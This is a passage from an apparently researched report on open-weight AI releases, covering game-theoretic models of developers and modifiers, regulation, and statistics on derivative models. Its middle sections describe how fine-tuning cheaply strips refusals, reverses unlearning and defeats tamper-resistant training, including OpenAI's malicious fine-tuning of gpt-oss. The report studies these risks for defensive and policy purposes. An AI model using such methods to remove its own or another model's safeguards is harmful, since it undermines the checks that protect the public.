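One of their numerical illustrations sets the adapter's revenue at 5 per unit of use, the fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness at 1.5. Their formulas then give these profits for the developer:

| Learning per unit of use (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best strategy | Fee | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 |
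| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 |

As learning becomes stronger, the best level of openness drops sharply and then rises almost to where it began. Two developers with similarly open models could therefore have opposite plans, one expecting to lose its customers and the other to keep them, and their fees would distinguish them better than their openness.

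This is the only one of the games in which a developer restricts openness because of what an adapter may do with the material the developer publishes. But the adapter hurts the developer by leaving, and the harm would be the same if the adapter had never changed the model.

### Rules that can backfire

Two of the games about openness also examine regulation. In the game by Qiu and colleagues, the regulator sets a threshold of openness and a penalty for models that fall short of it. If the threshold is full openness, the developer of the strong model from the earlier example, with the revenue share still fixed at 0.5, earns −0.04 by complying. With a penalty of 0.5, it earns 0.3 by keeping the model closed, so it pays the penalty. With a penalty above 0.8, it would lose money either way, so it withdraws the model. If the threshold is only 0.5, the developer earns 0.305 by complying, so the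 same penalty of 0.5 is just enough to make it open the model halfway.

Regulation can help both the developer and the adapter when the model is weak. In one of the paper's examples, initial performance is 0.1 and the developer would keep the model closed without regulation. A threshold of 0.6 with a penalty of 0.05 leads the developer to open the model and to bargain for 97% of the revenue instead of 53%. The adapter more than doubles the model's performance, the developer's payoff rises from about 0.048 to 0.058, and the adapter's rises from 0.048 to 0.109. When the model is strong, effective regulation mostly moves income from the developer to the adapter.

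Xu and colleagues consider a rule that requires full openness. The rule doesn't affect a developer that was already choosing Harvest, and it raises welfare if the developer was choosing Defend. A developer that was choosing Dominate charged a low fee to keep the adapter. At full openness it can't keep the adapter at any fee, so it switches to Harvest and raises its fee.

In the numerical illustration with k at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The adapter's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model has become easier to adapt, and first-period welfare (all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls from 29.6 to 16.6. In the second period, the adapter moves to a rival that is now cheaper to adapt, and welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5. Total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

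In this example, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of k. Solving the paper's formulas at these values gives a welfare loss only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, near the top of a permitted range that starts at zero. For every smaller k, the rule raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if the adapter's experience carries over to the rival's model, or if the published material does less to help the adapter switch. The calculation leaves out safety benefits and compliance costs. The result is a good reason to ask how prices would respond to a disclosure rule, but it is weak evidence that such rules generally do harm.

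Subsidies can also backfire by leading the developer to raise its fee. In another example, the government reimburses the adapter 0.5 per unit of use. For some values of k, the developer then raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and publishes less, so the adapter pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid without one. Xu and colleagues also model a merger between the developer and adapter. The merger removes the fee between them, which encourages more adaptation, but in their main case the merged company can't switch to a cheaper rival. The merger raises welfare when learning is strong but can lower it when learning is weak.

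Rules about modifiers' conduct are more relevant to the removal of safeguards. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) extend their earlier fine-tuning game by giving each product a level of safety as well as performance. The developer and the adapter can each invest in either, and customers pay for both. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

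In a simple case, the developer and the adapter invest only in safety, split revenue equally and have the same costs. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50, and earns a payoff of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing because the adapter will make up the difference. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the adapter 0.240, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, but the product is slightly less safe than it would be without regulation.

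With the equal split held fixed, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and at the lower end safety falls by a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies renegotiate after the rule is announced. The developer's share rises to about 88%, the adapter's profit falls to zero, and safety again ends at 0.49. They prove that some weak minimum will backfire in every game of this kind with quadratic costs, as long as neither company takes all the revenue. They also solved 49,686 numerical cases of the version with both performance and safety, and the rule again backfired when the minimum was just below the unregulated level.

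A minimum above the unregulated level can't backfire in this sense, and regulating both companies can benefit everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both companies prefer this outcome, but without a rule requiring the extra investment, neither could trust the other to make it once its own money was spent.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only modifiers could treat this result as a warning, but it applies only to developers that earn money from the finished product. If the developer's share of revenue is zero, the theorem no longer holds. The developer in the model then invests nothing in safety even without regulation, so a rule for modifiers can't reduce its investment.

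### What modifiers cannot do in these games

None of the five papers allows a modifier to strip safeguards or edit values in a way that harms the developer, mostly because their assumptions rule it out. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, final performance can't fall below the level the developer delivered. Qiu and colleagues make the same assumption, and note in a proof that no player will pay to make the model worse. In Habibi's theory, outside work can only raise quality. In the game by Xu and colleagues, the adapter's effort improves the product for users but doesn't change its safety. Even the paper about safety requires the adapter's product to be at least as safe as the original model, though the adapter can neglect to make it safer.

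A value edit is even harder to represent. Perplexity's political retraining of R1 barely changed its test scores, so Perplexity contributed almost nothing to performance, and *Fine-Tuning Games* would class it as a free-rider. Adding a second scale for safety wouldn't help much, because people disagree about whether the edit made the model better or worse. The developer's payoff would have to include its own preferences about what its model says, but in all five papers the developer cares only about money or, in Qiu and colleagues' case, money and reputation.

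The missing harm is easiest to add through reputation. If edited or stripped copies embarrass the developer and cut its reputational return from 0.8 to 0.4 in the earlier example, the weak model earns 0.06 if fully open and 0.08 if closed, so the developer no longer releases it. People who say that misuse discourages openness have this effect in mind. But the 0.4 is an assumption, and in the original formula reputation rises with the performance of the finished product, so a very capable derivative improves the developer's reputation even if its maker has removed every safeguard.

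Stripping could also change what a developer spends on safeguards without changing whether it releases. In the safety game with an equal revenue split, the developer builds 0.25 units of safety because it receives half of what customers pay for safety. If half of the market moves to stripped copies, for which nobody pays a safety premium, the developer's return on safety halves and it builds only 0.125 units. A study that counted only releases and withdrawals would not detect this change.

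Other games include misuse, such as Commey's and the one in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In the latter, an intermediate delay before release is best only when delay costs fall within a certain range. Both games are about attackers and defenders, and neither has an adapter who pays for the model or improves it. A developer deciding whether to release weights faces profitable adapters, unpaid hosts and people who strip safeguards, but these papers don't include all three in one game.

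The models also include little competition between developers. Xu and colleagues' model has one rival, whose price is fixed, and Habibi's has an open alternative that makes no decisions of its own. Qiu and colleagues leave competing developers for future work. Commey cites a game by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel in which developers do compete, but they choose how open to be while still racing to build the model, before there is a finished one to release.

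### One openness scale, and a share of free

Qiu and colleagues put every release on a single scale of openness, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They score real models by the share of components the developer kept closed, which hides whether outsiders can modify a model. Meta's Llama 3, whose weights people can download, scores 80% closed, and OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI never published, scores 82%. Yet anyone with the right hardware can retrain Llama 3 to remove its refusals, while nobody can do that to GPT-4 outside OpenAI's control.

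Modification depends mostly on whether the weights are public, which is close to a yes-or-no question. Documentation and training data make a modifier's work easier, but a developer can withhold both and still lose control of the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights while requiring large hosts to sign an agreement, so the model is completely open to someone who wants to edit its values but only partly open to a cloud company. A single measure of openness can't capture this difference between users. Xu and colleagues also combine weights, documentation, tools and license terms in one index, although an extension separates how much openness helps adapters of the developer's model from how much it helps them switch to a rival.

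The assumption of shared revenue is harder to apply to public weights. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, an adapter that rejects the deal gets nothing, because it can't obtain the model any other way. Once the weights are public under a permissive license, it can reject the deal and use the model anyway. With equal costs and an equal split, the adapter earns 0.1875 under the agreement. If it instead downloads the developer's model, which has a performance of 0.25, and keeps all the revenue, it raises performance to 0.75 and earns 0.5. It would therefore refuse to share revenue, and a developer that foresaw this would build nothing. Since developers do build and release such models, their return must come from somewhere else, such as hardware sales, paid hosting or reputation.

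A license with enforceable fees restores the bargain between the developer and the companies it can sue. The fine-tuning game may therefore describe Moonshot's talks with large cloud companies fairly well, and it describes closed models that customers adapt through a paid service even better. It barely applies to a model under the MIT license.

Qiu and colleagues avoid part of this problem because, in their model, the developer's share of revenue shrinks as openness rises and reaches zero at full openness. Habibi avoids it by setting the price of an open model at zero. But an open developer in Habibi's theory earns nothing from hosting its own model, while many real developers sell access to models that anyone can download.

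In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer sets both the openness of its model and the price of using it, with Alibaba as their example. Charging for use may be reasonable at intermediate levels of openness. Harvest, however, combines full openness with the high fee, and if full openness includes releasing the weights under a permissive license, another host could offer the same model for less. If competition pushed the fee for a fully open model down to 0.5, Harvest would earn the developer 2.81 instead of 7.81, even if it kept every first-period customer. With k at 0.10, Defend would still earn 6.79, provided that limited openness meant keeping the weights private. The developer would then withhold the weights in a case where it opens everything in the published game, solely because someone else can resell the model.

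## Experiments on removing safeguards, and a release that rested on one

The published games leave out the modifier who strips a model's safeguards. Researchers have directly measured what this costs by taking models that refuse harmful requests and trying to undo the refusals. OpenAI ran such an experiment on its own model before publishing the weights.

### What removal costs

In 2023, Qi and colleagues, whose work Tse and colleagues cite, showed that a small number of harmful training examples could undo a model's safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could erode it, so a well-meaning modifier can make a model unsafe by accident.

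If refusals are this fragile, a developer might instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model further until it no longer answers accurately about a chosen subject. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these methods. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which ten examples unrelated to the removed subject were enough, so unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

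Casper and colleagues compare defenses by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning they survive, where each step is one update to the model's weights. The leading safety-training and unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Researchers who design tamper-resistant methods often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the best lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Even a defense that lasted thousands of steps might not stop anyone, because an attack that long may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this slows attackers.

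At these prices, a developer should expect someone to remove the safeguards from any popular model it releases, so what the model can do without them matters most. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will therefore underestimate the risk, probably by more for larger models.

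### Two delays and two reasons

OpenAI said in spring 2025 that it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and it planned to do so by the end of June. On June 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer. He said the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported that he never explained what the progress was. KrASIA's *OpenAI delays release of open model* reported that OpenAI wanted to outperform DeepSeek's R1 and the French company Mistral's Magistral. The June delay looks like a decision about product quality, and Altman gave no safety reason for it.

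A month later, on July 11, Altman postponed the launch again with a week to go, this time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Gizmodo quoted the explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's Aidan Clark made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), writing, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 license on August 5, 25 days after the postponement.

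In these statements, Altman and Clark discussed irreversibility, which is a reason to take care over any flaw, but not what modifiers might do. OpenAI made the link to modification in documents it published with the weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to make them more harmful. It also quotes the company's existing position that developers should test open models for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

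### OpenAI modifies its own model

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call their approach malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own training methods.

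The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High, as their main yardstick. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned version did as follows:

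| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above the baseline of about 20% | Below | About level with all three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | Below the consensus score of 80% | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | Below the baseline of 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
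| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (52 procedures) | Below the baseline of 36.4% | Below | Clearly above |

Refusals hid the model's ability most clearly on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned one did better than the experts. Even after further training, the model fell short of the expert baselines at finding errors in laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

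Fine-tuning achieved less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by no more than the margin of error, to three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use.

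These results are for models from the summer of 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. A developer with an open model that capable could not expect such a reassuring result.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

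### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and the company says it acted on 11. For instance, it added training data on laboratory errors and introduced the test based on unpublished procedures.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and published its own account of the process. It classed six as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth. Under the narrow scope OpenAI set, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft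 and final papers, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed, and the one most relevant to the release decision, was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores but don't know which scores would have stopped the release.

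The assumed attacker also had limited resources, and METR notes that the review did not cover better-resourced modifiers. If a biology company extensively retrained the model for its own research and then released that version, other people could misuse a model more capable than any OpenAI had tested. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave such assumptions vague and should specify the attacker's skills, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. OpenAI described its attacker, which is more than many developers do, but readers still can't tell whether assuming a somewhat better-funded one would have changed the conclusion.

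### Why this counts as anticipation

OpenAI spent money and staff time finding out what modifiers could do with gpt-oss. It cannot have been reacting to modifications of this model, because nobody outside the company could modify it before August 5. OpenAI seems to have drawn on other developers' experience to anticipate what would happen to its own model. Its researchers knew what had happened to other companies' models, and the "uncensored" models they cite include R1 1776, Perplexity's political retraining of DeepSeek's R1.

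This is more direct evidence than a change in license terms or an unexplained delay, but it covers only safety stripping and harmful new capabilities. OpenAI did not report testing how value edits or resale would affect the company, and it chose a license that lets other cloud providers sell access to the model. That fits the release game's prediction that developers will deal with safety stripping before release and worry less about value edits, although one case is weak support.

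It is harder to say how much these tests contributed to the July delay. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for carrying out recommendations, which would fit within the 25 days between the postponement and the release, but METR's account does not give dates for the review. The first draft of the paper that reviewers saw already contained results for another OpenAI model, o4-mini, so the company had developed the method before it asked for comments. The delay may have given OpenAI time to finish work it had always planned.

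The published results also do not show that the tests could have changed the decision. OpenAI had publicly promised the model and twice set a date for it, and rivals were publishing strong models. A company determined to release whatever the results could have run the same tests and reported them in the same words. Ruling out that possibility would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if the fine-tuned model had scored far higher than o3.

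The rivals also affected the tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so the deciding comparison was OpenAI's own. As in the release game with a rival, the new models both reduced the marginal risk and strengthened the commercial case for publishing. The outcome alone isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

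The comparison contains errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They do not estimate which error is larger.

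### A second developer runs the test

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Thinking Machines has since reported doing the same with Inkling, which it released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cybersecurity tasks. The modified versions remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

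Thinking Machines writes that a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release, which is consistent with the laboratory studies. But the post describes the fine-tuning results without scores, and the company has its own reasons to publish, since modification is mainly a source of income for it. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is concentrating on customization for now and offers Inkling for fine-tuning through its paid service, Tinker.

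Both companies judged their models' risk largely by comparison with what was already available to download. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

### Making modification harder

A developer that dislikes the result of such a test could try to build a model that is harder to misuse after modification, instead of publishing a dangerous model or publishing nothing. Researchers have tried three main approaches.

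Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning. So far, the safeguards have withstood outside attackers for several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues report that methods which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer that used them would make its product worse to gain a delay that an attacker could overcome cheaply.

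Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has worked better. Casper and colleagues describe models that were trained on filtered data and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One team's filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it discarded many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering works best for whole fields of science, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and does little to control simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It also can't stop a model from using information supplied by a user. A model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

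OpenAI's own attempt shows that filtering can also achieve very little. The company reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data was not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general abilities would predict. Halving the data may have left enough for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues say that filters are difficult to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

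Filtering also has a commercial cost. A model that knows no virology is of little use to a vaccine company, so a developer that wants to sell to that company and publish a safer version has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single training run. The researchers, mostly at AE Studio and Anthropic, add small modules to a model and train it so that each module holds most of what the model learns from one kind of specialist text, such as virology papers. The developer can leave the virology module on for trusted customers and delete it from the version it publishes.

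In their most realistic experiment, they trained models of 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. One modular model replaced five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. A developer that needs only a full version and a public version would save about half the compute.

To measure what a model has lost, the researchers compare it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.60 means that it predicts text in the removed field as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training, so lower scores mean more thorough removal. When only half of the training data was labeled by field, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed fields and the filtered models scored 0.85. Filtering did worse because it let unlabeled specialist text through, while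 the modules seem to have absorbed much of it. Real training data is seldom completely labeled, so this advantage could matter in practice. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, though some of what remains is general language ability, which no one would want to remove.

The modular model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did, and far better than a model treated with unlearning. This was a mild test, because the imagined attacker had about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialist text, little more than 1% of the roughly 40 million that the 800-million-parameter models were trained on in each specialist field. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power would probably recover part of the missing ability, even from a filtered model. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a budget in the millions of dollars, would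 be in a far better position.

The largest model the researchers trained had 5 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. Removal became more thorough as the models grew, which is encouraging, but they ran each of their two largest sizes only once. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also don't expect clean separation where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily. They acknowledge that leading developers may not want the extra complexity.

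If the method works at full size, it could change some release decisions. Deleting the virology module would reduce the harm term in the release game without giving up the income from virology customers, so a developer that now withholds everything might publish most of its model. This would not help with the other things modifiers do. Hosts could resell the reduced model just as easily, and a developer can't prevent value edits by deleting its model's knowledge of politics.

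### Measuring the danger but not the decision

Experiments can estimate what it costs to remove a safeguard and what the modified model can then do. Two companies could see the same result and still make different decisions about release, because experiments cannot measure how much a developer cares about harm from the modified model.

The published record doesn't show whether these tests ever stop a release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both report tests that their models passed, but a developer whose model fails may withhold it without saying so, or retrain it until it passes, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing their thresholds before testing and reporting the models they withhold. If a company announced a limit, found that its model exceeded it, and kept the weights private despite commercial pressure, that would be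 much stronger evidence than a passed test that the prospect of modification had changed its decision.

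## Statistics on releases and derivative models

Anyone can see which models a developer has released, whereas the developer can keep a failed safety test private. Researchers have used this public record to study which kinds of models developers release. Others have counted derivative models, which is feasible because so many people upload them to one site, Hugging Face. None of these studies covers both the modification of models and what their developers did next.

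### Quality leads and open release

Habibi's theory predicts that companies keep a model closed when it is far ahead of the open alternatives. Habibi tested this prediction on 86 language models from a list kept by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. These were the models with a reported or estimated score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. The list goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and probably ends around January 2024, when Habibi began collecting the paper's other data.

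For each model, Habibi subtracted the score of the best open model available at the time, and then estimated how the chance of open release changed with that lead:

$$\Pr(\text{open}) = \alpha + \beta\,(Q - Q^{*}_{\text{open}}) + \gamma X$$

Here Q is the model's score, Q* is the best open model's score, and X is the set of controls. The controls were the model's own score, whether its developer was for-profit, and whether the developer was Google, Meta or Microsoft.

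A 10-point larger lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release, and adding the controls hardly changed this. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely to publish a model than other organizations. The three large technology companies were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, which put them about level with nonprofits and universities. The 21-point estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 39 points. With only three companies in the group, Meta's policy on Llama could account for much of this difference. The standard errors are also calculated as if each model were a separate decision, although one company policy may cover many models.

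Once Habibi included the lead, a model's own score made almost no difference. This result fits a company protecting its sales and a company worried about safety stripping about equally well, because a developer that judged danger by marginal risk would also look at the lead. So although more capable models are usually more dangerous, the result doesn't show that developers respond to competition and not to danger.

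Habibi also examined whether a release attracts outside work, comparing the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of 4,800 other programmers before and after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period. But their activity was already rising somewhat before the release, and Habibi had no data on which of them used LLaMA. Even if the release caused the increase, this shows only that publishing weights can stimulate research, not that the research made Meta any more willing to publish again.

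### Releases since early 2024

Later releases fit Habibi's result about quality better than the results about types of companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss performed about as well as the leading open models in the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI kept its stronger models closed. Meta is harder to reconcile with the finding about large technology companies. As Xu and colleagues note, it made Llama weights widely available through 2025 but offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own apps and an online service for developers.

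Meanwhile, several Chinese companies moved toward open releases. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Baidu and MiniMax had previously favored closed models. All four are for-profit companies, so the difference between for-profit developers and others may have narrowed. The thousands of models stripped of their safeguards that people had already published by then evidently did not deter these companies.

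Repeating Habibi's regression on current models would require a benchmark other than MMLU, because the best models now score close to the maximum on it and leads of 10 points have become rare.

### Counting derivatives

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 derived from Google's models. The report's ratios imply about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

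Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives that same month. The figures probably differ because the sources define derivatives differently. In March, Hugging Face had counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the Qwen name. None of these counts includes models that companies fine-tune for their own use and never upload.

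*hf derivatives monthly*, an undocumented dataset on Hugging Face with figures from about June 2026, sorts derivatives by type. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that changes a model's behavior when run with it. A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

| Developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Quantized copies |
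|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta (two accounts) | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

Qwen's lead comes mostly from adapters, which make up 70% of its total. Without them, it would be only slightly ahead of Meta and Google. Google and Meta each have more fully fine-tuned derivatives than Alibaba. The categories are rough, since the dataset lists no merged models for any developer even though people often merge models. They also show little about why people modify a model, since an adapter that teaches medical vocabulary is counted the same way as one that changes the model's politics or removes its refusals.

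Most derivatives probably have few users. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads. A developer could reasonably worry about one derivative that draws away its customers while ignoring the many adapters that few people use.

The share of downloads that goes to repackaged versions is harder to measure. The closest figure from Hugging Face is independent developers' share of downloads, which rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of these developers' work consists of compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. But the 39% also includes individuals' original models and excludes copies that companies repackage, so the share for repackaged versions could be higher or lower. Automated systems also inflate download counts, especially for small models.

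### Models with safeguards removed

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports how many models on Hugging Face have had their safeguards deliberately removed. It found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Merged models and related datasets brought the total to 12,360 entries. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 2.9 million models that RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports were on the site in May 2026, so most people who modify models do so for other purposes.

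Modifiers published about 89 original stripped models a month until a tool that automated the work appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. They classed a quarter of these as explicitly malicious, such as those built for hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous.

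An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models and reported an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten must account for at least a seventh of all downloads of these models. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models as unsuitable for some audiences.

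*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found more than three times as many stripped models as 10a Labs did when compressed copies are left out of the 10a Labs total, even though its count ended about a year earlier. 10a Labs counted those copies separately, which may explain part of the difference. It also relied on keyword searches and used GPT-5 to sort the results, without checking a sample by hand. Models labeled "uncensored" do not always comply with unsafe requests. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, they complied with 74% of them.

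Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the stripped entries that 10a Labs found, although Qwen has almost five times as many derivatives overall. Modifiers therefore seem to have stripped Llama much more often in proportion to its other uses, and Meta, its developer, later withheld the weights of a major new model. The two may be linked, but the difference in stripping rates has more ordinary explanations. The count begins in early 2024, when Chinese models made up only 1% of new stripped entries, so Llama had a head start. Qwen's many adapters also make its rate of stripping look low. 10a Labs attributes the later growth in stripped Qwen models to availability, meaning that people strip models that are already widely used.

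### Lost license terms

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a model and its derivative and found that the derivative had a different license from the original in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to more open ones. When modifiers changed the Gemma license, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement, so many of these changes probably violate those terms.

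Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That would fit the release game, in which a license has no effect on modifiers who don't expect the developer to enforce it. But some modifiers may never have read the license, or may have accepted whatever their software filled in by default.

License terms are followed less often when people build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked about 362,000 links between models and applications and judged that 35.5% violated the model's license. Most violations involved a model with a license written specifically for machine learning and an application with a permissive license. Only 0.4% of the applications using models with machine-learning licenses kept a license of that type.

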